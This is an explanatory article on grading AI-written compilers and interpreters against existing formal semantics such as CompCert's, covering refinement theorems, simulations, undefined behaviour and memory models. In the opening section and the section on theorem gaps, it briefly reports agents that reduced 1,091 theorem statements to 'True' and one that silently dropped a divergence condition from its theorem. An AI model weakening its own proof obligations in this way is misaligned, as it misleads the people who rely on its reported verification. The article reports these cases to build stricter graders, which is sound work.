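# Grading AI-written compilers and interpreters with existing formal semantics of programming languages

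## What a formal language definition is and how it can serve as a grading standard

A compiler translates a program from a source language, such as C, into a target language, usually the instructions of some processor. Most compilers work in stages, and between stages they hold the program in an intermediate representation, a language that nobody programs in but that makes a particular transformation easy. An interpreter runs the source program directly, without translating it. AI coding agents now write compilers and interpreters, and some also write a mathematical proof of correctness. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a small compiler that an agent built from scratch, including the proofs, in 34 days under Rinard's supervision.

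Grading a compiler or interpreter requires knowing what the source program is supposed to do. For most languages, this is specified in a long English document. For a few, including C, ML, WebAssembly and the Ethereum Virtual Machine, researchers have written a mechanized semantics, a definition of what every program in the language does, in a form that software can reason about. A grader can check a new compiler or interpreter against this existing definition.

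### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. The relevant ones here are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL4. People and agents write definitions, theorems and proofs in them, helped by a large and changing body of automation that searches for proof steps. This automation doesn't need to be correct, because a small component called the kernel checks the resulting proof. In Rocq, as Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes, the user's commands build a complete proof object, which the kernel then re-checks from the start. At worst, a bug in the automation produces a proof that the kernel rejects.

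A grader therefore doesn't need to read the proof. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed a small fleet of agents that produced everything from application code to a processor design in five weeks. No human reviewed any of the proofs, and Hickey focused on statements, designs and rulings. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states the general rule that the user has to trust the specification and the checker, and nothing else the model wrote.

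Someone still has to read the specification, because the kernel will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using parallel agents to move CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, from Rocq to Lean. The first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the project had still compiled. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports a subtler case. The agent could not prove that compiled programs run forever whenever their sources do, so it quietly dropped the relevant condition from the theorem statement and proved the rest.

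Reading the statement also means reading every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. In a theorem about a compiler, most of that material is the semantics of the source and target languages.

### A semantics in miniature

Hutton (2023), in *Programming language semantics*, teaches the subject with a language that has only integers and addition. With printing added, it is large enough to show everything needed here. An expression is a number, a sum `a + b`, or `print a`, which outputs the value of `a` and then keeps it as its own value. A small-step semantics defines one step of execution at a time. Writing `n` and `m` for numbers, four rules suffice:

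1. `n + m` steps to the number that is their sum.
2. `print n` steps to `n` and outputs `n`.
3. If `a` steps to `a'`, then `a + b` steps to `a' + b`, and `print a` steps to `print a'`, with the same output as the inner step.
4. If `b` steps to `b'`, then `n + b` steps to `n + b'`, with the same output as the inner step.

Rule 4 applies only once the left side has become a number, so evaluation runs from left to right. Here is one program, executed to the end:

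```
print (1 + 2) + print 4
  →  print 3 + print 4
  →  3 + print 4            output 3
  →  3 + 4                  output 4
  →  7
```

The observable behaviour of this run is what an outsider can see, namely that it outputs 3, then 4, and ends normally. The intermediate expressions are not visible, so a compiler can replace them with quite different steps.

The other common style defines the language by an evaluator, a recursive function that takes an expression and returns its result. Programmers tend to find this easier to read, but it runs into trouble as soon as a language has loops. Proof assistants work with functions that always return an answer, and an evaluator does not return when its input program runs forever. Owens, Myreen and colleagues, in *Functional Big-step Semantics*, solve this with a clock, a step counter that many authors call fuel. When the fuel runs out, the evaluator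 stops and returns a special time-out result. For the small language it looks like this:

- A number returns itself and uses no fuel.
- For `a + b`, evaluate `a`, then evaluate `b` with the fuel that is left, spend one unit, and return the sum.
- For `print a`, evaluate `a`, spend one unit, output the value and return it.
- If a unit is due and none is left, the whole run ends in a time-out, with the output so far.

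Given the same program and 4 units of fuel, the evaluator adds 1 and 2 (3 units left), outputs 3 (2 left), outputs 4 (1 left), and adds 3 and 4 to return 7 (0 left). With 3 units, it prints both numbers and times out before the last addition. The fuel it needs equals the number of small steps because each operation uses one unit. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (2018) recommends such a clock as an intermediate step in proving that an evaluator and a set of small-step rules define the same language.

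Fuel becomes useful once the language gains a construct such as `forever a`, which evaluates `a`, uses one unit of fuel and starts again. Owens and colleagues define a program as running forever if it times out for every initial amount of fuel, as `forever (print 1)` does. A program terminates if some amount of fuel produces a value, and in the remaining cases it has crashed. The output of a program that runs forever is the limit of the increasingly long outputs produced with more fuel. Their definitions use up fuel only where the evaluator calls itself on something no smaller than before, as in a loop, so most proofs don't have to track it. With a very large initial amount of fuel, the same definition used in proofs also works as an interpreter for test programs. A mechanized semantics that can be run this way is called an executable semantics.

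### The four parts of a verified compiler

The small language needs a target. Take a machine with a stack of numbers and three instructions: `push n` puts a number on the stack, `add` replaces the top two numbers by their sum, and `out` prints the top number and leaves it there. The compiler turns a number into a `push`. It turns `a + b` into the code for `a`, the code for `b` and an `add`, and `print a` into the code for `a` and an `out`. The example program becomes

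```
push 1, push 2, add, out, push 4, out, add
```

The correctness theorem is that, for every expression, if the source rules give output *t* and value *n*, then the compiled code, started on any stack, outputs *t* and ends with *n* on top of that stack. The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. The theorem has to cover any stack because the code for `b` runs when the value of `a` is already on the stack. The first published compiler proof, from 1967, covered a similar translation from arithmetic expressions to a stack machine, and researchers had mechanized it by 1972, according to CompCert's *Context and motivations*.

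A verified compiler consists of a source semantics, a target semantics, the compiler itself, and a proof that connects them. When both languages already have a formal semantics, the grader supplies those and fixes the theorem to be proved, and the submitter supplies the compiler and the proof. Lean already supports this division of work. Its manual describes a "challenge" file in which the grader writes the theorem statement, and a tool that replays the submitted proof in Lean's kernel and checks that it proves that statement.

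Even in the toy language, the choice of semantics can decide whether a compiler passes. If a compiler emits the code for `b` before the code for `a`, the compiled program still leaves 7 on the stack, but it prints 4 before 3, so the theorem is false and the compiler fails. Hutton's original rules let either side of a sum step first, so both printing orders are legitimate and the same compiler should pass. C also leaves much of its evaluation order open, and a C compiler picks one order. Semantic preservation, the usual standard for compilers, therefore allows compiled code to show only behaviours the source program allows, but doesn't require it to show all of them.

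Recent projects with AI agents have divided the four parts in different ways:

| Project | Source semantics | Target semantics | Compiler | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon (Rinard) | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| One pass of the CertiCoq compiler (Paraskevopoulou) | existing | existing | existing | agent |
| CompCert4Lean (Wang and colleagues) | agents, translated from CompCert | agents, translated from CompCert | agents, translated from CompCert | agents, rebuilt in Lean |
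| SafeJIT (Ebner) | none | existing, for RISC-V | agents | agents |

Axon shows the risk of having one agent write the semantics, the compiler, and the proof. Its two semantics total about 700 lines, alongside roughly 31,000 lines of theorems. Rinard writes that he scanned the semantics and found them broadly plausible, but did not rigorously audit them. If the agent misunderstands division, for example, it can make the same mistake in both the semantics and the compiler, and the proof will still succeed. An existing semantics that other people have read and used for other purposes is much less likely to contain the same mistake as the compiler.

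*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents a small JavaScript engine that compiles programs while they run, and proves that the engine never crashes. The proof uses the official model of the RISC-V processor and covers the finished executable, which most compiler proofs do not. But the theorem doesn't include a semantics of JavaScript, so an engine that printed 8 for `3 + 4` could satisfy it. Ebner states explicitly that he has not proved that the engine computes what the JavaScript standard specifies.

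The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For CompCert, Leroy listed the two semantics, the unverified parts at either end (the parser, the assembler and the linker), the tools that turned the compiler itself into an executable, and the proof assistant. He worried least about the proof assistant and thought the semantics were perhaps the most delicate item, since no proof can establish that a formal definition agrees with an English standard. His remedies were expert review, tests on executable versions, and proofs connecting the definition to others developed independently, all of which a widely used semantics has had time to receive.

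### One theorem for every program

Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, called compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The difficult part is defining the source and target languages. Once those definitions exist, the specification takes a few lines and covers every program the compiler could be given. It does not depend on how the compiler works inside, so a grader can write it before the first submission arrives and use it for all of them. Similarly, an interpreter must produce, for every source program, only results that the source semantics allows.

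Most software has no specification comparable to a formal language definition. A payroll system, a photo editor and a booking site each need their own, and whoever writes it can make mistakes that no proof will reveal. An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification instead. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents search for a faster version of a program, along with a proof that it is equivalent to the original. This gives the agents a precise requirement to meet, but it only works if the original program already behaves as desired, and the work has to start again for each new program.

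Four languages have definitions mature enough to grade against.

C is widely used in operating systems and embedded devices, and its standard leaves the effect of many programming errors undefined. CompCert defines most of C in Rocq, and now also in the Lean port. Another definition of C is written in K, a framework that derives interpreters and provers from a language's rules.

ML is a family of functional languages with strict type checking, including Standard ML and OCaml. CakeML defines a substantial dialect of Standard ML in HOL4, using the clocked style described above.

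WebAssembly is compact, low-level code that web browsers run at nearly the speed of native programs. WasmCert defines it in both Isabelle and Rocq.

The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) is the stack machine that executes smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum network. KEVM defines the EVM in K, and newer definitions exist in Lean.

### Three kinds of evidence

A submitter can support the claim that a compiler is correct with a proof about the whole compiler, a check of each run, or tests. A proof about the whole compiler covers every input program, so the compiler needs no further supervision once the proof is done. But the proof has to be updated whenever the code changes. In Axon, the proofs usually lagged well behind the functionality, and the project was unverified for most of its 34 days.

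Translation validation checks the output of each compiler run instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate program, the validator, compares the source with the compiled code and accepts or rejects the pair. Since no program can decide equivalence in every case, a validator will sometimes reject correct code. Leroy showed that an unproved compiler gives guarantees as strong as a proved one if the validator is proved correct and the compiler reports an error whenever the validator rejects. Axon's optimizations use a similar method, and each produces a certificate to help the checker. An early version of one optimization relied on a false assumption about loops that assign several constants to the same variable. The checker rejected the optimization for those loops but accepted it for others, where it was sound. The agent later proposed a new way of assigning registers that made some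 programs up to 1.85 times faster. It went into use within the hour because no proof had to change.

Testing requires the least from the submitter, whose tool can be written in any programming language and needs no proof. The grader runs a program through both the executable semantics and the submitted tool, then compares the observable behaviour. The result covers only the programs tested. Rinard's proofs caught a bug that tests could easily have missed, in which the compiler generated no code for copying a floating-point variable from the stack to a register. Tests caught a different bug, in which the compiler stored values in x18, a register that Apple's system software reserves for itself. The formal model of the processor had no obvious place for that restriction, so a correct proof could have missed the bug.

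## Stating the theorem that a compiler or interpreter must satisfy

Proofs, per-run checks and tests can all support the same claim about a compiler. The grader has to state that claim exactly, as a target theorem, before judging any of them. The theorem is only a few lines long, but a small omission can let a useless tool pass.

### What counts as a program's behaviour

An event, in CompCert's sense, is a call to a function outside the program, such as a system call that writes a character. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, records three things for each event: the name of the function, the arguments the program supplied, and the result the environment returned. A trace is a sequence of events. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* distinguishes four outcomes:

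- `Terminates(t, r)`: the program ends after the finite trace `t`, with exit code `r`.
- `Diverges(t)`: after the finite trace `t`, the program runs forever without another event.
- `Reacts(T)`: the program produces an infinite trace `T`, as a server does if nobody shuts it down.
- `GoesWrong(t)`: after the finite trace `t`, the program reaches a state where it has not finished but no rule of the semantics applies.

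If we treat the final value as the exit code, the program `print (1 + 2) + print 4` in the previous section's small language terminates with the trace 3, 4 and the exit code 7. The program `forever (print 1)` reacts, and `forever 1` diverges with an empty trace. No program in that language can go wrong, because that would require something like a division operator with no rule for division by zero.

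Running time, memory use and the values of variables do not appear in the trace, so a compiler may change them. For example, a compiler may shorten `x := 1; x := 2` to `x := 2`, but not `print(1); print(2)` to `print(2)` (Leroy 2017, *The formal verification of compilers*).

CompCert also includes a proof that every program has at least one behaviour. Without it, a theorem about "every behaviour of the compiled code" could hold simply because the compiled code had none.

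### Semantic preservation

Write `B(p)` for the set of behaviours that the semantics gives to a program `p`. The theorem for a compiler is then:

```
For all source programs p and target programs c,
  if compile(p) = OK(c), then
    for every behaviour b in B(c)
    there is a behaviour b' in B(p) such that
      b = b',
      or b' = GoesWrong(t) and b begins with the trace t.
```

CompCert's *Module Complements* contains this theorem and its proof for C and assembly code. If no behaviour of `p` goes wrong, the last line never applies, and the compiled program can do only what the source program could have done. This one-way relation is called refinement. Wang and colleagues set a theorem of this kind as the goal for the agents that ported CompCert to Lean. Their version gives both languages the same description of external functions, so that a call to the operating system means the same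 thing before and after compilation.

### Why refinement and not equality

It may seem safer to require `B(c) = B(p)`. The following C program shows why that would be a mistake:

```
int f(void) { putchar('f'); return 1; }
int g(void) { putchar('g'); return 2; }
int main(void) { return f() + g(); }
```

Since C does not specify the order of the two calls, the source has two behaviours, one that prints `fg` and one that prints `gf`, both with exit code 3. The compiled program has only one behaviour because it makes the calls in a fixed order. If the theorem required the two sets of behaviours to be equal, every ordinary C compiler would fail on this program. The order can affect the result as well as the output. In Leroy's version, `f` adds 1 to a shared variable and returns the new value, while `g` subtracts 1 and returns the new value. If the variable starts at 0, the sum is 1 when `f` runs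 first and −1 when `g` does.

Optimizations also remove behaviours. Suppose one thread runs `a := x + 1; b := x + 1` while another runs `x := 1`, with `x` initially 0. The pair (a, b) can end as (1, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 2). A compiler that computes `x + 1` only once and copies the result to `b` rules out (1, 2), which is legitimate because the source program allows that outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

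A grader could also require only that the compiled program satisfy whatever specification the source program satisfies, which is weaker than refinement. Leroy points out that under the specification "print a prime number", a compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. This weaker theorem also depends on each application's specification, so the proof may have to be redone when the specification changes. Refinement avoids this because, in CompCert, it implies that compiled code satisfies every specification its source satisfies, as long as the specification rules out going wrong.

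### What undefined behaviour permits

The last line of the theorem covers undefined behaviour. For example, a compiler might replace the comparison `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is a signed 32-bit integer, with "true". For every value of `x` below 2,147,483,647, the comparison is true and the two programs behave identically. At that value the addition overflows, and the C standard leaves the effect undefined. In a semantics that follows the standard, the source program therefore goes wrong, the compiled program may continue in any way, and the compiler passes. The C manual from GNU, the project behind the GCC compiler, describes the same optimization, in which GCC may treat the test in `if (i < i + 1)` as always true.

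GCC also has an option, `-fwrapv`, that makes signed overflow wrap around to the most negative number. Under that rule the comparison is false at the largest value, so replacing it with "true" changes the behaviour of a valid program. Clight, the subset of C that Leroy described as CompCert's source language in 2009, also defined the result of signed overflow, so the theorem for Clight doesn't allow the replacement either. The grader's choice of semantics therefore determines which optimizations are legal.

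The grader has to make another choice about the output before the error. Leroy compares three fragments much like these:

```
(1)  puts("start"); return 1/0;
(2)  puts("start"); return 0;
(3)  int q = 1/0; puts("start"); return q;
```

The C standard allows a compiler to turn (1) into either of the others. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that the misbehaviour can even come before the operation that causes it. CompCert's theorem allows (2) but not (3), because `b` has to begin with the trace `t`, and in (3) the program may crash before it prints anything. A grader who wants to accept everything that the standard accepts should delete "and `b` begins with the trace `t`". The stricter version is more useful to programmers, since the last message before a crash comes from the part of the program that ran before the error. It also guarantees that if every run of a faulty source program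 begins with a certain trace, so does every run of the compiled code.

Either version makes omissions in the source semantics dangerous. If the rule for multiplication were missing, every program would go wrong at its first multiplication, and the theorem would allow the compiled code to return anything. A type system can remove this danger if there is a proof that well-typed programs never go wrong. The grader can then restrict the theorem to well-typed programs and drop the last line.

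### A complete proof for a stack machine

The stack machine from the previous section needs one more instruction, `mul`, which replaces the top two numbers by their product. The compiler turns `a * b` into the code for `a`, the code for `b` and a `mul`. For `(2 + 3) * 4` it produces

```
push 2, push 3, add, push 4, mul
```

Let `exec(code, s)` be the stack that remains after the machine has executed `code` on the stack `s`, with the top of the stack on the left. The obvious statement to prove is

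```
exec(compile(e), []) = [value(e)]
```

This is true, but a proof by induction on the structure of `e` fails. For `a * b`, the induction hypotheses cover the code for `a` and the code for `b` only when each runs alone on an empty stack. In the compiled program, the code for `a` has more instructions after it, and the code for `b` starts with the value of `a` on the stack, as in the previous section.

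Two faulty compilers show that these assumptions are too weak. Suppose a compiler translates the number `n` into `clear, push n`, where `clear` empties the stack. The statement holds for the expression `4`, but inside `(2 + 3) * 4` the code for `4` deletes the 5 that the machine has just computed. Another compiler might translate `n` into `push n, halt`. The statement again holds for a single number, but in any larger expression the machine stops too early.

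The lemma therefore has to cover any stack `s` and any remaining code `k`:

```
exec(compile(e) ++ k, s) = exec(k, value(e) :: s)
```

Here `++` joins two lists of instructions, and `::` puts a number on top of a stack. For a single number, the lemma is just the definition of `push`. For a product, the proof takes three steps:

```
exec(compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [mul] ++ k, s)
  = exec(compile(b) ++ [mul] ++ k, value(a) :: s)      lemma for a
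  = exec([mul] ++ k, value(b) :: value(a) :: s)        lemma for b
  = exec(k, (value(a) * value(b)) :: s)                definition of mul
```

Sums work the same way, with `add` in place of `mul`. Setting `k` and `s` to empty lists gives the original statement. The example runs as follows:

| Remaining code | Stack, top on the left |
|---|---|
| push 2, push 3, add, push 4, mul | empty |
| push 3, add, push 4, mul | 2 |
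| add, push 4, mul | 3, 2 |
| push 4, mul | 5 |
| mul | 4, 5 |
| none | 20 |

The lemma for `2 + 3`, with `push 4, mul` as the remaining code, covers the steps from the first row to the fourth. The lemma for `4`, with `mul` as the remaining code and 5 on the stack, covers the step from the fourth row to the fifth. Executing `mul` then completes the computation.

Large proofs need the same generalization. In the CertiCoq pass that Paraskevopoulou's agent verified, the main theorem covers every possible continuation (the code that runs after the translated expression). A grader doesn't have to specify such lemmas in advance, because they are part of the submitter's proof. The target theorem is only about complete programs.

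### Forward and backward simulation

Induction on the structure of the program stops working once the language has loops, because one loop body can run any number of times. Most proofs then follow the execution step by step, using a relation that says which source states match which target states. In CompCert's *Module Smallstep*, such a relation is a forward simulation if, in essence, it meets these conditions:

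1. Every initial source state matches some initial target state.
2. If a source state is final with exit code `r`, any target state that matches it is also final with exit code `r`.
3. If `s1` matches `s2`, and `s1` steps to `s1'` with the events `t`, then the target can go from `s2`, in one or more steps with the same events, to a state that matches `s1'`.

In the example, the source takes two steps, from `(2 + 3) * 4` to `5 * 4` and then to `20`. These three expressions match the first, fourth and last rows of the table. The machine simulates the first source step with three instructions and the second with two. The other rows need no matching expression.

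Condition 3 is too strict for a compiler that removes useless steps, because some source steps then correspond to no target steps. Allowing zero target steps without any other restriction would accept incorrect compilers. Leroy gives the example of a compiler that translates an empty infinite loop into no instructions. Each step of the loop corresponds to zero target steps, which the relaxed condition accepts, yet the source program runs forever and the compiled program ends. The usual solution is to attach a measure, such as a natural number, to each source state and require it to decrease whenever the target takes no step. A natural number can't decrease forever, so the target must eventually take a step.

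A forward simulation shows that every source behaviour that doesn't go wrong is also a behaviour of the compiled program. The theorem the compiler must satisfy needs the opposite direction, since the compiled program might have other, bad behaviours. A backward simulation matches each step of the compiled program with source steps that account for it. It also requires that the compiled program never gets stuck as long as the source is safe. CompCert includes a proof that a backward simulation implies the relation between behaviours stated in the theorem.

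Backward simulations are harder to prove directly than forward ones. In the third row of the table, the machine is about to execute `add` with 3 and 2 on the stack. The remaining code, `add, push 4, mul`, is not the compiled form of any expression. A backward proof would have to reconstruct a source expression from half-executed code like this at every point the machine could reach. A forward proof starts from a source step, and the compiler's definition gives the instructions that carry it out.

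Most proofs therefore establish forward simulation and then use determinism to obtain the other direction. Suppose the source cannot go wrong and the compiled program has exactly one behaviour, `y`. Forward simulation implies that every source behaviour is in `B(c)`, which contains only `y`. The source has at least one behaviour, so its only behaviour is `y` and the two sets are equal.

Input complicates this argument, because a program that reads a character behaves differently for each character. CompCert's lemma has one condition for each language:

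- The target is determinate: two steps from the same state can differ only because the environment gave different answers, and the same answer always leads to the same next state.
- The source is receptive: if it can take a step in which the environment gives one answer, it can also take a step in which the environment gives any other possible answer.

If the compiled program reads the letter `b`, receptiveness guarantees that the source also has a step that reads `b`. Forward simulation gives matching steps in the compiled program, and determinacy ensures that these are the steps it took. This method doesn't apply to standard models of multithreaded programs, because threads can run in different orders, which makes the compiled program nondeterministic.

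A forward simulation can't be proved directly from full C either, because the program with `f() + g()` has two behaviours and the compiled program has only one. CompCert's *Module Compiler* therefore starts from a version of C with a fixed evaluation order and proves a forward simulation for each of the compiler's 21 passes. Two of these simulations compose by matching a state of the first language with a state of the third if some state of the second matches both. Composing them all gives a forward simulation from fixed-order C to assembly code, which the proof converts to a backward simulation once, at the end. A separate backward simulation shows that fixed-order C refines full C. Six of the passes are optional, and the proof treats a pass that the user has switched off as one that changes nothing, so the theorem holds for every combination of settings.

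This proof needs a semantics for every intermediate language, but none of these semantics appears in the final theorem. So a submitter can invent any intermediate languages, and the grader has to read only the semantics of the source and target languages.

It is also better to state the target theorem in terms of behaviours than to prescribe a kind of simulation. Chappe notes in *The Sims* that the measure-based simulations common in verified compilers do not relate some pairs of programs that a more general definition does. If graders required one kind of simulation, they could reject a correct compiler just because its proof used a different method.

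### Closing the gaps in the plain theorem

The theorem applies only if `compile(p) = OK(c)`. A compiler that reports an error for every program therefore satisfies it, and Leroy calls such a compiler "verified, although useless". He regards the range of programs that a compiler accepts as a matter of quality, to be established by testing. A grader who wants a proof can add a totality clause:

```
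For every program p in Supported,
  there is a target program c such that compile(p) = OK(c).
```

`Supported` might be the set of all well-typed programs whose functions stay below a certain size. Some such limit is reasonable because a function may, for example, need more stack space than the target's instructions can address. The grader has to define the set, since a submitter could choose the empty set. Axon has a totality theorem. CompCert's Lean port has test evidence instead, and Wang and colleagues report that it passes all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's own small test suite at two optimization levels.

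Another common shortcut is to prove the theorem for terminating programs only:

```
If p has the behaviour Terminates(t, r), then so does c.
```

A server is supposed to run until somebody stops it, so the condition is false and the theorem places no restriction on the compiled code. A compiler could turn every program that consists of an endless loop into one that exits at once. This is the case that Paraskevopoulou's agent dropped from its theorem. A human-written proof for a closely related pass had covered programs that run forever, but the agent proved, with a counterexample, that the same technique doesn't work for the new pass. The missing clause is:

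```
If p has the behaviour Diverges(t) or Reacts(T), then so does c.
```

The two clauses together are enough for programs that cannot go wrong, provided the target is deterministic. If the target is nondeterministic, the compiled program could satisfy both clauses and still have a wrong behaviour alongside the right one. The full theorem covers this case because it applies to every behaviour of the compiled code.

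The plain theorem also assumes that the compiler compiles the whole program at once, whereas most C projects compile each file separately and link the results. CompCert has an additional theorem for separate compilation. If every file compiles and the C files can be linked into a whole program, then the assembly files can also be linked, and the result refines the whole C program. This theorem covers only files compiled by CompCert, so it does not apply to a project that links in a library built with GCC.

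The theorem also needs to specify what may happen when a compiled program runs out of memory. The semantics in Leroy's proof give programs unlimited memory, so his theorem does not cover a compiled program that exhausts the real machine's stack. CakeML's theorem explicitly allows compiled code to stop early when it runs out of memory.

### Interpreters, optimizers, type checkers and translators

An interpreter produces no target program, so the theorem has to compare its results with the source semantics directly. Let `interp(n, p)` run the program `p` with `n` units of fuel and return either `Done(t, r)` or a time-out. For a deterministic language, the grader needs two statements:

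```
Soundness:     if interp(n, p) = Done(t, r),
               then p has the behaviour Terminates(t, r).
Completeness:  if p has the behaviour Terminates(t, r),
               then interp(n, p) = Done(t, r) for some n.
```

Soundness and completeness are worth having only together. An interpreter that always times out is sound, and one that returns 0 when it has little fuel but the right answer when it has plenty is complete. Leroy proves both properties for a small language with loops, relating a definition that gives only final results to one that proceeds step by step.

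For a language like C, this form of completeness is too strong, because an interpreter that evaluates `f() + g()` in one order will never produce the result of the other order. The theorem can instead require that if every run of `p` terminates normally, the interpreter returns some result with enough fuel. Soundness then guarantees that `p` allows that result. For programs that run forever, the theorem must also require that whatever the interpreter has printed when it times out is a prefix of a trace that `p` allows. If the program is deterministic, every finite prefix of its trace must also appear with enough fuel.

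An optimizer is a compiler whose source and target languages are the same, so the same theorem applies. An optimizer that returns its input unchanged satisfies the theorem, including the totality clause, so the grader has to measure separately whether programs become faster. Many optimizations are valid only under a condition. For example, replacing `x / 4` with a right shift by two bits requires that `x` is not negative, because −5 / 4 is −1 in C while the shift usually gives −2.

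Refinement also makes the direction of a change important. Consider two ways to end a C function that works on a linked list:

```
(1)  return ((*p)->tail = NULL);
(2)  (*p)->tail = NULL; return (*p)->tail;
```

Leroy uses this pair to show that replacing (1) with (2) is incorrect. If the list is circular and `p` points to the `tail` field of its only element, the assignment also sets `*p` to NULL. Fragment (1) then returns NULL, while (2) dereferences a null pointer. The reverse replacement is valid because (2) goes wrong in exactly the case where the two differ.

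A type checker can be compared with the language's typing rules, if the mechanized semantics includes them:

```
check(p) accepts if and only if the typing rules accept p.
```

The two halves of this statement rule out, respectively, a checker that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. Requiring only that accepted programs never go wrong is not enough, because a checker that rejects everything would satisfy that requirement. So would one that accepts `if true then 1 else 1 + "a"`, which runs without trouble but is not a legal ML program.

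A translator between two high-level languages has to satisfy the compiler theorem, but the equation `b = b'` may not make sense, because the two languages can represent the same result differently. The grader then needs a relation that matches source values with target values, and a similar relation for events if the languages have different output functions. In Paraskevopoulou's theorem, two data structures correspond if they have the same constructor, which is the label for the kind of structure, and their fields correspond. Any function corresponds to any other function. The theorem therefore determines the whole result of a program that returns a list of numbers. If a program returns a function, the comparison of results establishes only that the translated program also returns a function. A grader who cares about such programs must also require that the two functions give corresponding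 results for corresponding arguments.

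## Grading C tools: CompCert's semantics and the K semantics of C

For C, a grader can use either CompCert's semantics or the K semantics of C to define the source behaviours in the compiler theorem. Both differ somewhat from the C standard on which programs have undefined behaviour, and the differences affect which compilers pass.

### CompCert C and Clight

CompCert has two definitions that can serve as the source language. One, CompCert C, is close to the C that people write. Its expressions may contain assignments and function calls, and its semantics leaves much of their order open. CompCert's manual demonstrates this with the expression `a() + (b() + c())`, in which each function prints its own name. The semantics allows all six orders, including `b a c`, where `a` runs between the two calls in parentheses. Inria's *Non-determinism and sequence points in C* explains that the C standard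 allows this too, because parentheses group the additions without forcing one side to finish before the other begins.

Clight is simpler. In CompCert's *Module Clight*, expressions have no side effects, and assignments and function calls are separate statements. The compiler's first pass translates CompCert C into Clight and chooses an evaluation order as it does so. It turns `return f() + g();` into something like this:

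```
t1 = f();
t2 = g();
return t1 + t2;
```

CompCert C is the right choice for a tool that accepts ordinary C, such as a complete compiler or an interpreter. Clight suits a back end (the later stages of a compiler) or a translator that produces C from another language. Clight's fixed evaluation order makes proofs easier, and a back end proved correct for Clight loses no generality, because the grader can put CompCert's first pass in front of it and combine the two proofs into a theorem about CompCert C.

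The grader also has to choose one version of CompCert and keep to it, because the definitions change. CompCert's release history shows that version 1.8 added side effects within expressions. Version 3.10 added a formal semantics for bit fields (structure members that occupy a chosen number of bits), which CompCert had previously emulated. The target processor matters too, because it can change how a C program behaves. The type `long` has 4 bytes on 32-bit processors and 8 on 64-bit ones, and a plain `char` can be negative on x86 but not on ARM.

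### Blocks, permissions and undefined values

All of CompCert's languages, from C down to assembly, use the same memory model, in which memory consists of separate blocks. In CompCert C, each variable and each `malloc` allocation has its own block. A pointer is a pair of a block and a byte offset. Pointer arithmetic changes only the offset, so it cannot turn a pointer to one variable into a pointer to another.

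Each byte has a permission that determines what the program may do with it. CertiKOS's *Library compcert.common.Memtype*, an adapted copy of the model's interface, lists the levels:

- Freeable: every operation, including freeing the memory.
- Writable: reading, writing and pointer comparison.
- Readable: reading and pointer comparison.
- Nonempty: pointer comparison only.
- Empty: nothing, because the program has not yet allocated the byte or has already freed it.

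A byte also has a maximal permission, which its current permission can never exceed. After allocation, the maximal permission can only decrease. A compiler can therefore rely on a constant keeping its value, even when the program calls a function whose code the compiler doesn't have.

Consider these declarations in a C function:

```
int i = 2;
int a[2] = { 12, 34 };
int c = 56;
int *p = &c;
int u;
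```

The array `a` has a block of 8 bytes, and `c` has a block of 4 bytes. The pointer `p` holds the pair (block of `c`, 0). Reading `a[1]` loads bytes 4 to 7 of the array's block and gives 34. Reading `a[i]` would need bytes 8 to 11, which have no permission, so the load fails and the program goes wrong. On a real machine the same read might well return 56, if `c` happens to come right after `a`.

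The pointer `a + 2` is legal as long as the program doesn't read through it, because C allows pointers to the position just past the end of an array. CompCert's *Module Memory* defines a weaker notion of a valid pointer for this case.

Reading `u` is a different kind of error. A new block is readable but its contents are undefined, so the load succeeds and returns a special value, `Vundef`. A C program goes wrong if it tries to compute with that value.

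### Memory injections

A compiler doesn't keep this arrangement of blocks. An early pass of CompCert moves variables such as `i`, whose address the program never takes, out of memory. A later pass combines a function's remaining local variables into a single block, the stack frame. The proof then has to relate two memories with different layouts, and it does so with a memory injection, a function that gives the new location of each source block. For the example, it might be:

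```
inject(i) = none
inject(a) = (frame, 0)
inject(c) = (frame, 8)
```

Under this injection, a pointer to `c` in the source program corresponds to offset 8 of the frame in the compiled program. Wherever the source memory holds a defined value, the compiled memory must hold the corresponding value. Source blocks must also not overlap in the frame. If a faulty compiler placed `c` at offset 4, an assignment to `c` would change `a[1]`, and the proof would fail because the two blocks overlap.

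In the compiled program, `a[2]` reads offset 8 of the frame and returns 56. Refinement allows this because the source program has already gone wrong at that point.

Injections do not appear in the conclusion of the compiler theorem, so a submitter can relate the two memories in some other way. A grader should read the theorem's assumptions about external functions, where injections do appear.

### Events and external calls

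CompCert's semantics has four kinds of event: the calls to outside functions described earlier, reads of volatile variables, writes to volatile variables, and annotations, which are markers that the programmer places in the source together with some values. C programs use volatile variables to communicate with hardware devices. A compiler that removed a second write to a volatile variable as redundant would change the trace and fail.

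An event can contain integers, floating-point numbers and pointers to global variables, which it identifies by name. It can't contain the address of a local variable, since compilation changes such addresses. When the manual's example program prints the factorial of 10, the event records a call to `printf` with the name of a string constant and the number 3628800. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program makes the same call, but the C library produces the text.

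CompCert does not define each library function. It treats an external function as a relation between the arguments, the memory before the call, the result, the memory afterwards and the trace. The theorem assumes that every such relation has certain properties, of which these matter most to a grader:

- The function changes only memory that is writable, and it never raises a maximal permission.
- It produces at most one event.
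- If the environment gives the same answer, the function returns the same result and leaves the same memory.
- If an injection relates two memories, a call that is possible in one is also possible in the other, with the same events and corresponding results.

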